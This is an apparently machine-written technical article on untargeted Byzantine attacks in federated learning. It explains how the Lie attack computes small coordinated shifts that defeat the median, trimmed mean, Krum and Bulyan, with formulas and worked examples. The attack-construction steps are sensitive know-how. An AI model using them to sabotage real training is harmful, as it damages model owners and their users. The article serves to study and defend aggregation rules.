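# Untargeted Byzantine attacks on federated learning: the Lie and ByzMean attacks against Krum, RFA and SignGuard

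## Federated learning and attacks that aim only to lower accuracy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates into a single model. Since the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. In an untargeted Byzantine attack, some clients exploit this by sending false updates solely to make the finished model less accurate. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a shift small enough to pass for ordinary variation between clients can do the damage. This method is known as the Lie attack (or ALIE), and ByzMean is one of several attacks that extend it. Most defences change the aggregation rule, which is the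 function the server uses to combine updates. Krum, RFA and SignGuard are rules of this kind.

### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and described the procedure that most later studies follow. In each round of training, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, a vector $w_t$ of parameters. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and sends back only the update. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by the number of examples it holds, and applies the average to the model to get the starting point for the next round.

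An update can take more than one form. In the simplest version (FedSGD), client $k$ computes the gradient $g_k$ of its loss, the vector that points in the direction in which its prediction error grows fastest, and the server takes one step against the weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the training examples. The clients can also take the step themselves. If each client $k$ computes $w_t - \eta g_k$ and sends these new parameters, the server's weighted average of them is the same $w_{t+1}$, because the weights add up to one. This form also lets a client take many steps on its own data before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues named this method federated averaging (FedAvg) and found that it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which helps greatly when the clients are phones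 on slow connections. The two forms agree exactly only for a single step, because after that each client computes gradients at its own parameters.

In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also cover FedOpt, in which a client takes several steps and sends the difference between its new parameters and those it received. They note that some studies of poisoned training data report FedAvg but ran FedOpt. For an attack that measures its shift in standard deviations, it makes little difference whether clients send gradients or parameters, at least with one local step. Every client subtracts $\eta g_k$ from the same $w_t$, so the standard deviation of the parameters is $\eta$ times that of the gradients, and shifting the gradients up by one standard deviation shifts the parameters down by one standard deviation.

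Clients' data can be IID (independent and identically distributed) or non-IID. In the IID case, every client's examples come from the same distribution, as when an experimenter divides a dataset at random, and each client's gradient is on average the gradient for the whole dataset. In the non-IID case, the distributions differ, and one client's loss can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the overall loss. Data on real phones is non-IID because each phone reflects one person's habits. Experimenters often imitate this by drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter sets how unequal the mixes are. The difference matters for security because a rule that looks for unusual updates relies on honest updates being similar. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) point out in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, that the server may reject honest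 updates as outliers when honest clients differ widely.

### Byzantine clients and what they may know

A Byzantine client can send anything to the server. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on the "Byzantine generals problem". *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) includes both accidental faults, such as crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections, and deliberate, coordinated attacks. An attacker who controls the connection between client and server does not need to own the devices. If $m$ of $n$ clients are Byzantine, the attacker fraction is $m/n$. Robust rules generally assume that this fraction is below one half, and how large it could be in a real attack is disputed.

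Even the weakest attacker has its own clients' data and the model the server sends out each round, so it can work out what its clients would have sent if they were honest. A stronger attacker also reads all the honest clients' updates before sending its own, and the strongest knows the aggregation rule as well. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which proposed Krum, assumes an attacker with all of this knowledge and lets the Byzantine clients work together. This assumption is prudent when designing a defence, because a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also covers one who knows less. Showing that an attack works under the same assumption proves less, since few real attackers could read every honest update in time.

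According to Baruch and colleagues, an advantage of the Lie attack is that the attacker can estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates using only its own clients. This estimate depends on the data being IID and on the attacker controlling a representative portion of the clients. Zhang and colleagues, however, class the Lie attack among those that use other clients' updates, and they describe the attacker as computing the mean and spread directly from the honest clients. Two published results for the Lie attack may therefore assume attackers with quite different access to honest clients' updates.

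### Lowering accuracy or planting a backdoor

An untargeted attacker wants accuracy to fall on all inputs alike, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to err only on chosen inputs, such as photographs of one person or images with a certain pattern in the corner. The model should otherwise work as usual, so that nobody becomes suspicious. Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using 12 Byzantine clients out of 51 and a bright square of five by five pixels as the pattern. The server used a trimmed mean, a robust rule explained below. The model still classified 95.3% of ordinary images correctly, against 96.1% without an attack, and it gave the attacker's label to every test image that carried the square.

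"A Little Is Enough", which introduced the Lie attack, calls the aim of only lowering accuracy "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no future benefit and the server will notice the poor accuracy and respond. The server might, for example, block groups of clients and watch the effect. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues instead treat failed training as the harm itself, which can come from a saboteur who needs no further benefit or from a faulty machine that has no goal.

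The objection that the server will notice an untargeted attack also holds only if the server knows what accuracy to expect. Baruch and colleagues nearly concede this in their backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. The backdoor cut ordinary accuracy from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under three robust rules, and they judged that a server training a model for a new task would probably not find this suspicious. If so, an untargeted attack that lowered accuracy by the same few points could also go unnoticed. Their objection therefore applies much less to an attacker who settles for a moderate drop in accuracy than to one who ruins the model.

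The usual measure of harm is test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the model classifies correctly, compared with the accuracy of the same training without an attack. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a model reduced to guessing still scores about 10%. Studies differ in which accuracy they report. Yin and colleagues report final accuracy. In the procedure of Baruch and colleagues, the server tests the model after every round and keeps the best version. This favours the defence, because a run that climbs to 60% and then collapses to 10% counts as 60%. González and colleagues also take the best accuracy under each attack, but then report the lowest of these figures over a whole set of attacks, so resisting only the attack a rule was designed for is not enough for a good score. Zhang and colleagues average over many attacks or defences, which gives a broad picture but can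 hide a complete failure of one defence against one attack. For backdoors, Zhang and colleagues also report the attack success rate, the share of poisoned test examples that receive the attacker's label.

### Why the average fails, and two simple repairs

If the server takes a plain average of the clients' updates, one malicious client can set the result to any vector. Suppose the attacker wants the average of $n$ updates to equal $U$, and the other $n-1$ updates add up to $S$. The attacker's client sends $nU - S$, which makes the average $U$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one client has the same control over any linear combination in which every client has a non-zero weight.

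In an example with invented numbers, five honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, and the average is 1.0. Suppose the fifth client is instead Byzantine, and its attacker wants an average of −1.0. The other four updates add up to 3.8, so the client sends 5 × (−1.0) − 3.8 = −8.8. The parameter then moves by the same amount as it would have with honest clients, but in the opposite direction. Setting the average exactly requires knowing the sum of the honest updates, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send any very large number without knowing that sum.

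The two standard defenses treat each coordinate of the update vector separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values that the clients sent for a coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, as Yin and colleagues define it, removes the largest and smallest values, a fraction $\beta$ of the total at each end, and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$ and five clients, it removes one value at each end.

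| Values the server receives | Average | Median | Trimmed mean ($\beta$ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −8.8 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, −8.8, −8.8 | −2.98 | 0.8 | −2.37 |

With one Byzantine client, both repairs work. Whatever number the fifth client sends, the median and the trimmed mean stay between 0.9 and 1.0, so the client has little influence. With two Byzantine clients, the trimmed mean breaks down because one false value survives the trimming. The guarantee of Yin and colleagues therefore requires $\beta$ to be at least the attacker fraction, which the server has to guess. A higher guess makes the server discard more honest values. The median needs no such setting. In their analysis, the trimmed mean has the better error rate when each client holds few examples, while the median tolerates gradients with heavier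 tails.

The name "trimmed mean" covers several rules. Baruch and colleagues include two others, one that averages the $n-m$ values closest to the median and one that averages the $n-2m$ closest. They used the second in their experiments.

### The crude attacks these rules were built to stop

In a random noise attack, the client ignores its data and submits a vector of values drawn from a normal distribution. In sign flipping, the client reverses the sign of an honest update, and often enlarges it, so that the model moves towards higher error. In label flipping, the client follows the protocol but trains on false labels, for example by labelling every digit $y$ as $9-y$.

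Yin and colleagues tested their two rules, the median and the trimmed mean, against label flipping on MNIST. With 40 clients, 5% of them Byzantine, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With a small neural network and 10% of clients Byzantine, accuracy under averaging fell from 94.3% to 77.3%. The two rules recovered less of this loss, reaching 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. They did not report either rule's accuracy without an attack, so the rule itself may account for some of the remaining gap.

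Trimming can bias the result even when it removes the false value. In a small example from González and colleagues, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose average is (4, 5, 6), and a fourth client flips signs. The trimmed mean is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), because trimming removes the highest honest value in each coordinate along with the false value at the bottom.

Crude attacks also remain effective. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over the defences in their benchmark, over IID and non-IID data and over two training methods. Random noise lowered this average from 95.1% to 66.5% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 50.3% on CIFAR-10, and sign flipping lowered it to 57.9% and 54.2% respectively. On CIFAR-10, only one of the benchmark's six more elaborate untargeted attacks did comparable harm. These averages include defences designed against backdoors, so they don't show how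 well the median or the trimmed mean performs in particular. Across the untargeted attacks on MNIST, the median kept an average accuracy of 72.5%, but the trimmed mean kept only 59.1%, slightly less than the 62.4% of plain averaging.

Both rules also have a weakness in high dimensions, because displacements that are small in each coordinate can add up to a large one over the whole vector. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the rules as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but says they are not optimal as the number of parameters $d$ grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares their error with that of the best possible rules. If the standard deviation of the gradients is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, and nothing more is assumed about them, the error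 of either rule can reach the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of attackers. The best possible rules achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The CIFAR-10 model of Baruch and colleagues had about a million parameters, which makes the worst-case ratio about a thousand.

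## How the Lie attack builds its update

The Lie attack shifts every coordinate by an amount small enough that the result stays among the honest values. Random noise and reversed signs instead produce values far from the honest ones, which a median or a trimmed mean can discard. The Lie attack does its damage by repeating the small shift over many coordinates and many rounds. Baruch and colleagues measure the shift in standard deviations of the honest updates, so the attacker can shift values further when the honest updates vary more.

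### The algorithm

The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. For each coordinate $j$, estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest updates.
2. Count how many honest clients the attacker needs on its side for a majority: $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$.
3. Find in a table of the normal distribution the largest $z$ at which about $s$ honest values should still lie further out than $z$ standard deviations on the chosen side.
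4. Send the same vector from all $m$ Byzantine clients, with coordinates $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$.

The value of $z$ depends only on $n$ and $m$, so the attacker can look it up once and repeat the other steps every round. Baruch and colleagues use $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced SignGuard, uses $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$. The signs differ because clients send parameters in the first paper and gradients in the second, so both shifts push the model the same way. The normal distribution is symmetric, so $z$ is the same for either sign.

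The attack chooses $s$ so that the false value becomes the median. Suppose all $m$ Byzantine clients report the value $v$ for some coordinate and $s$ honest clients report values beyond it. Then $m + s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$ values, a majority, are at $v$ or beyond, so the median cannot fall short of $v$. The $s$ honest values beyond $v$ are too few to include the middle one, so the median is $v$. Trimmed means that keep the values nearest the median therefore keep the false values, which equal it.

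In an invented example, five honest clients send gradients of −1.4, −0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is about 1.03. With four Byzantine clients, $n = 9$ and $s = 5 - 4 = 1$, so one of the five honest gradients has to lie beyond the false value, which gives $z \approx 0.84$. Each Byzantine client sends 0.1 − 0.84 × 1.03 ≈ −0.77. The server receives, in ascending order, −1.4, four copies of −0.77, −0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5, so the median is the fifth value, −0.77. The attack has changed the median from positive to negative, although the false value lies well inside the honest range.

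The same four clients could do little if the honest clients' values were close together. With honest values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the standard deviation is only 0.14, so the false value is 0.88 and the median falls from 1.0 to 0.88. The model would still move in the right direction, but slightly more slowly.

### Two formulas for the size of the shift

The first public version of "A Little Is Enough" sets $z$ by

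$$z_{\max} = \max_z \left( \Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} \right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. In the example that Baruch and colleagues give, 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, so $s = 26 - 24 = 2$, the fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, and $z$ is 1.75.

Later papers use a different fraction. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give

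$$z_{\max} = \max_z \left( \Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-m} \right)$$

which for the same example is 24/26, or about 0.92, and yields a $z$ of 1.43. The change probably dates from 2019 as well. An anonymous reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to the NeurIPS conference restated its condition with the fraction $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$, which equals the later one once $s$ is written out.

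Only the later formula fits the argument about the median. The $n - m$ honest clients are the only ones scattered around the mean, so the expected number beyond $z$ is $(n-m)(1 - \Phi(z))$. Setting this equal to $s$ gives $\Phi(z) = (n-m-s)/(n-m)$. Dividing by $n$ treats the Byzantine clients as if they could also land in the tail. At $z = 1.75$, only about one of the 26 honest clients in the example should lie beyond the false value, but the attacker needs two.

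For 50 clients and normally distributed honest values, the two formulas give the following shifts.

| Byzantine clients | Honest clients needed ($s$) | Share of honest clients needed | $z$, dividing by $n-m$ | $z$, dividing by $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 21 of 45 | 47% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 (20%) | 16 of 40 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 15 (30%) | 11 of 35 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 20 (40%) | 6 of 30 | 20% | 0.84 | 1.17 |
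| 24 (48%) | 2 of 26 | 8% | 1.43 | 1.75 |

The attack's best-known example therefore comes from the extreme end of the range. An attacker with a fifth of the clients can control the median only within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean, and one with two clients out of 50 gets a $z$ of zero. Baruch and colleagues note that $z$ grows with the total number of clients, because larger groups contain more extreme values, but they hold $s$ at 2, so the attacker always controls nearly half of the clients. At a fixed 20%, the later formula gives a $z$ that rises only from 0.25 with 50 clients to about 0.32 with very many.

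Baruch and colleagues expect the false value to become the median "with high probability", but their formula only makes the expected number of honest clients in the tail equal to $s$, and the actual number varies from one coordinate to the next. If honest values are independent and normal, and 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond $1.43\sigma$ in about 60% of coordinates, and beyond $1.75\sigma$ in about 28%. Having fewer than $s$ honest values in the tail weakens the attack only slightly, because the false values still shift the median towards the tail, to or near the honest value closest to them.

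For the same reason, the later formula gives roughly the largest shift that any false values can cause in a median. If the attacker sends values further out than $z_{\max}$, the median becomes the honest value now in the middle, which is near $z_{\max}$. If the attacker sends values closer in, the median shifts less than it could. $z_{\max}$ is therefore about the best choice against a server that takes the median, but this reasoning does not apply to rules that average or that select a single client.

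The calculation also depends on the shape of the noise. Baruch and colleagues reason that updates are normal because they are IID. That does not follow, but averaging a gradient over many examples does tend to make it roughly normal. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider nearly normal noise a fair description of standard image recognition with large batches, but expect heavier tails on imbalanced datasets and language tasks. Heavier tails can reduce the shift. If the honest values followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, only 14 of 40 honest clients would lie beyond $0.25\sigma$. The attacker with ten clients needs 16, so the ceiling for the median would drop to about $0.16\sigma$.

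### What the attacker has to know

An attacker that uses only its own clients' updates, as Baruch and colleagues propose, gets rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation even when the data are IID. With 12 such updates, the estimated mean is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29\sigma$ in a typical coordinate, and the estimate of $\sigma$ is off by about a fifth. The error in the mean is large compared with the shifts in the table, but its direction is random and changes every round, whereas the shift always has the same sign. An attacker with few clients therefore sends an inaccurate update in any one round, but its shifts still accumulate over many rounds.

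It is less clear how many clients make a representative sample. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Baruch and colleagues this, and also whether the 12 Byzantine clients in their experiments could see the other clients' data, which the evaluation did not state. The reviewer considered the second question serious because, if the attackers could see that data, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without it.

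Recent studies still differ on how the attackers get the honest statistics and how they choose $z$. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), the attackers pool the updates they computed before the attack and estimate the honest statistics from those. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows every client's data, and treats $z$ as a constant that sets the attack's strength. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) takes the mean and spread from the honest updates and computes $z$ from $n$ and $m$.

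### Why a small shift does lasting harm

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on how $\sigma_j$ compares with $\mu_j$, since the mean gradient is what should move the parameter. Xu and colleagues work this out for a coordinate whose honest mean is positive. If the rule outputs the false value, as a median can, the result has the wrong sign as soon as

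$$z > \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

If the server takes a plain average, the honest clients dilute the shift to $z\sigma_j m/n$, and the sign reverses only when

$$z > \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

When a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, flipping the sign of a coordinate takes five times as large a shift with plain averaging as with the median. At $z = 0.25$, the median flips every positive coordinate whose mean is less than 0.25 times its standard deviation, while averaging flips only those whose mean is less than 0.05 times it.

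Xu and colleagues note that in Baruch and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of a coordinate is larger than its mean. To test the effect of this, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10, both without an attack. At each step they computed the vector a Lie attacker would have sent and compared its proportions of positive and negative entries with those of the honest gradients. The Lie vector had markedly more negative entries, a difference that SignGuard later checks for.

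The sign argument explains only part of the harm. The attack subtracts $z\sigma_j$ from every coordinate, whatever the sign of the honest gradient, so where $\mu_j$ is negative the shift enlarges a step that was already in the right direction. If positive and negative coordinates balance, the attack adds a long vector whose direction is nearly unrelated to the true gradient's, so the false update need not point against the true gradient overall. The added vector raises every parameter.

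This push does its damage by accumulating over many rounds. If ten of 50 clients are Byzantine and the median equals the false value at $z = 0.25$, the shift in one round is $0.25\sigma$, not much larger than the random error of about $0.16\sigma$ in the mean of the 40 honest updates. Over 100 rounds the shifts add up to $25\sigma$, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, to about $1.6\sigma$. Both totals are multiplied by the step size, and the estimate ignores how gradients change as the model moves.

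In practice the gradient does change, and eventually pushes back. Consider a single parameter $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value and $a$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The honest gradient is $a(w - w^*)$ on average, and the server applies $a(w - w^*) - z\sigma$. Training settles where this is zero:

$$w = w^* + \frac{z\sigma}{a}$$

The parameter stays off target by $z\sigma/a$ however long training lasts, and the loss stays $z^2\sigma^2/(2a)$ above its minimum. The same shift moves the model further when the loss is flatter. Small batches also help the attacker because they make the honest gradients noisier. A gradient's standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in the batch. Karimireddy and colleagues used batches of 32 examples per client in their tests partly because the larger spread makes the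 Lie attack harder to resist.

They also proved that the problem extends beyond the median. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the clients' gradients are shuffled within each round. This includes any rule without memory, because without a record of earlier rounds it makes no difference which client sent which gradient. For each such method there is a training problem, with a loss as well-behaved as in the example above, on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of $\delta\sigma^2/a$, where $\delta$ is the attacker fraction. If there are enough clients, more rounds do not remove this error. The theorem describes the worst case and does not predict the effect of the Lie attack. Against a median with normal noise and a small $\delta$, the excess loss from the Lie attack grows only with $\delta^2$.

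The shift is invisible in any single round, but it accumulates over many rounds, which harms the model and also allows a server that tracks each client's gradients to detect it. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), which calls the method the Variance attack, tested a defence that adds up each client's gradients over time. By the 100th round, the sums of any two honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a Byzantine client were at least 12.5 apart.

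One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Baruch and colleagues raised a more basic objection. The robust rules came with guarantees that hold only if honest updates lie close together, so showing that the rules fail when honest updates are spread out might be a tautology. The answer depends on how often the assumption holds in ordinary training, and El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, measured this. For the median, their guarantee requires

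$$(n-m) \cdot \text{variance} < \lVert \text{mean gradient} \rVert^2$$

where the variance is the expected squared distance of an honest gradient from the mean. Krum and Bulyan need a similar condition. In 400 training runs under attack, including runs with the MNIST model and the 51 clients of Baruch and colleagues, the variance was often at least ten times too large. Krum's condition failed at every step in 394 of the runs, and in the other six neither condition held for more than four steps out of 3,000.

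These measurements are a fairly good answer to the charge of tautology, because they show that the guarantees don't cover normal training. They are weaker evidence that $\sigma_j$ exceeds $\mu_j$. With 39 honest clients, if the variance is ten times the most that the median's guarantee allows, the noise in a gradient is about half as long as the mean gradient. A guarantee can therefore fail well before the spread is large enough for a small shift to reverse most signs.

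### The 2019 experiments

Baruch and colleagues divided the training data among 51 clients. Their MNIST model had one hidden layer of 100 units and nearly 80,000 parameters, and their CIFAR-10 model was a small convolutional network. To find how large a shift must be to matter, they first had every client, not only the Byzantine ones, shift its parameters by $z$ standard deviations and send them to a server that took a plain average.

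| Shift of every client ($z$) | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

No aggregation rule could help here, because every update was shifted. The test therefore measures the effect of the full shift on the model. A shift of half a standard deviation halved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by only seven points on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. On MNIST, the clients' updates soon become similar, and their small spread limits how far the attacker can shift them.

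Baruch and colleagues then had 12 of the 51 MNIST clients (24%) shift their parameters by $1.5\sigma$. The attack lowered accuracy under every rule, most of all under Krum, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients shifted their parameters by $1\sigma$. They report the CIFAR-10 losses as percentages, which must be relative to the original accuracy, because an accuracy of 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points.

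| Rule (CIFAR-10, 20% Byzantine, $z$ = 1) | Reported drop | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |

The undefended average did best in both experiments. On MNIST, the 12 false updates moved it by only 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36 standard deviations, because the honest clients diluted them. But a single client sending huge values can ruin an average, so Baruch and colleagues did not recommend going back to it. They suggested that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one client send huge values and the rest apply the small shift, which is close to the later ByzMean attack.

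Comparing the two tables shows roughly how much of the shift each rule let through. Under Krum, which adopts a single client's update, accuracy was about 20%, almost the same as when every client shifted by $1\sigma$. This would be expected if Krum chose a false update in nearly every round. Under Bulyan, accuracy was close to the result when every client shifted by $0.5\sigma$.

The trimmed mean's result is more puzzling, because the rule is meant to limit the influence of a minority, yet it did worse than no defence. The variant in these experiments keeps the $n - 2m$ values closest to the median. Suppose that 41 honest values are normally distributed and ten false values sit $1\sigma$ above the honest mean. The false values pull the median to about $0.3\sigma$, so they are only $0.7\sigma$ away from it. The rule therefore keeps most of them among the 31 nearest values, and most of the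 values it discards are honest ones on the opposite side. The average of the remaining values is roughly $0.4\sigma$ to $0.5\sigma$ from the honest mean, while a plain average of all 51 values is only $0.2\sigma$ away. The implied accuracy of 33% fits a shift of that size.

The abstract of the conference paper by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) also states, in general terms, that the attack makes defences consistently select the Byzantine clients and discard honest ones. It adds that fewer than 25% of the clients can cut accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes. The paper's first version claimed a cut of that size only for CIFAR-10.

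### Shifts larger than the formula allows

The shifts in these experiments were larger than either formula allows. With 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, $s$ is 14, which gives a $z$ of about 0.6 with the formula that divides by $n$ and about 0.36 with the one that divides by $n - m$. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5. They explain that they reduced it from 1.75 to leave room for errors in estimating the mean and spread, but 1.75 was the value for 24 Byzantine clients out of 50, twice as many as took part. For the CIFAR-10 attack, taking 20% as ten clients, the two limits are about 0.49 and 0.28, and they used 1.

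Baruch and colleagues justify the attack on Bulyan separately. Bulyan first selects a subset of the updates by applying Krum repeatedly, and then takes a trimmed mean of the subset. If all the false updates pass the selection, they form a larger share of the subset than of the full set. Baruch and colleagues put this share at up to 48% when the attacker has 24% of the clients. In their outline of Bulyan, the subset has $n - 2m = 27$ members, which would make the share 12/27, or 44%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a subset of $n - 2m - 2 = 25$, which gives the 48%.

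The argument is sound, but it does not fully justify the shifts used. If 12 of the 25 updates in the subset are false, the formula that divides by the number of honest clients allows a shift of 1.43, close to the 1.5 used on MNIST. With 12 false updates among 27, it allows only 1.11. On CIFAR-10, ten false updates would make up about a third of the subset. The formula would then allow a shift of roughly 0.6, but the attack used 1.

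Accuracy still fell by half under Bulyan, and by nearly as much under the trimmed mean, which has no selection stage to raise the attacker's share. The formula gives the point at which false values stop being the median, not the furthest the attacker can go unnoticed. A trimmed mean can keep values well beyond that point, as in the calculation for 41 honest clients, and Krum does not use the median. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that small, coordinated shifts can defeat these rules when the attacker controls a fifth or a quarter of the clients, but they do not show how much harm the attack does at the $z$ its formula prescribes.

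## Krum, and why it selects the Lie update

Krum compares whole updates by the distances between them and outputs a single client's update, the one closest to its neighbours. The argument about the median does not apply to Krum, yet it lost more accuracy than any other rule in the 2019 experiments with the Lie attack. This happens because, in a model with many parameters, every honest update is far from the average of the honest updates. A Lie update is close to that average, so it is nearer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

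### The score

A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine clients can defeat it. One sends a vector so far away that it drags the average of all the updates out of the honest region. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest sum. Krum prevents this by ignoring the most distant updates. For each update $v_i$, the server finds the $n-m-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

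$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

Krum returns the update with the lowest score as the result of the round. The server must fix $m$ in advance, and Krum requires $2m + 2 < n$, so a server with 50 clients can allow for at most 23 Byzantine ones.

Krum handles crude attacks well. In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter, and a Byzantine client sends −8.8. With $n = 5$ and $m = 1$, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other values. The Byzantine value scores about 186 and the honest ones between 0.02 and 0.05, so the server adopts 0.9 or 1.0, which tie for the lowest score.

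### What Blanchard and colleagues proved

The guarantee concerns the average direction of Krum's output $F$. If $g$ is the true gradient, there must be an angle $\alpha$ below 90° for which

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\lVert g \rVert^2 > 0$$

On average, the output then has a positive component along the true gradient, so a small step against it should lower the loss. A further, more technical condition limits how large the output can get. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum meets both conditions if the honest updates are IID and

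$$\eta \sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n-m+\frac{m(n-m-2)+m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one coordinate, so $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. With 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 19.6, so the gradient has to be almost 20 times as long as the noise. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so clients whose noise is as long as the gradient would need batches nearly 400 times as large.

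The proof allows Krum to select a Byzantine update in every round, provided that the update is close enough to the honest ones. Krum selects a Byzantine update only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update, which limits how far it can be from them.

The condition also fails near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient has length at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which they call "almost flat". When $\eta$ is 20, the gradient in this region can still be large, and the measurements of Krum's condition in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* suggest that training usually begins inside it.

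### Multi-Krum

Krum discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages $q$ updates with low scores. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum, removing the selected update and repeating until the server has $q$ updates. They sketched a proof that this keeps the guarantee for large $n$ if $2m + 2 < n - q$. Another version needs less computation because it calculates the scores once and averages the $q$ best updates, but they left open whether it is resilient.

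Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, claim the first proof that this faster version is robust. The claim seems too strong, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) already proved a bound for a slight adaptation of this version, for any $m < n/2$ and $q \le n-m$. The 2026 work does add a sharper measure of robustness, with upper and lower bounds for both rules.

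### Bulyan

Bulyan addresses a weakness that Krum has in high dimensions. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that "convergence is not enough", because an attacker can make training converge to a poor model. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 paper's attack on Krum, in which the attacker sends the average of the honest updates with one coordinate set to a large value. If honest updates vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, they lie about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from their mean, so the attacker can shift one coordinate by roughly that much without making the update stand out. In the MNIST model of Baruch and colleagues, with nearly 80,000 parameters, this would be about 280 standard deviations.

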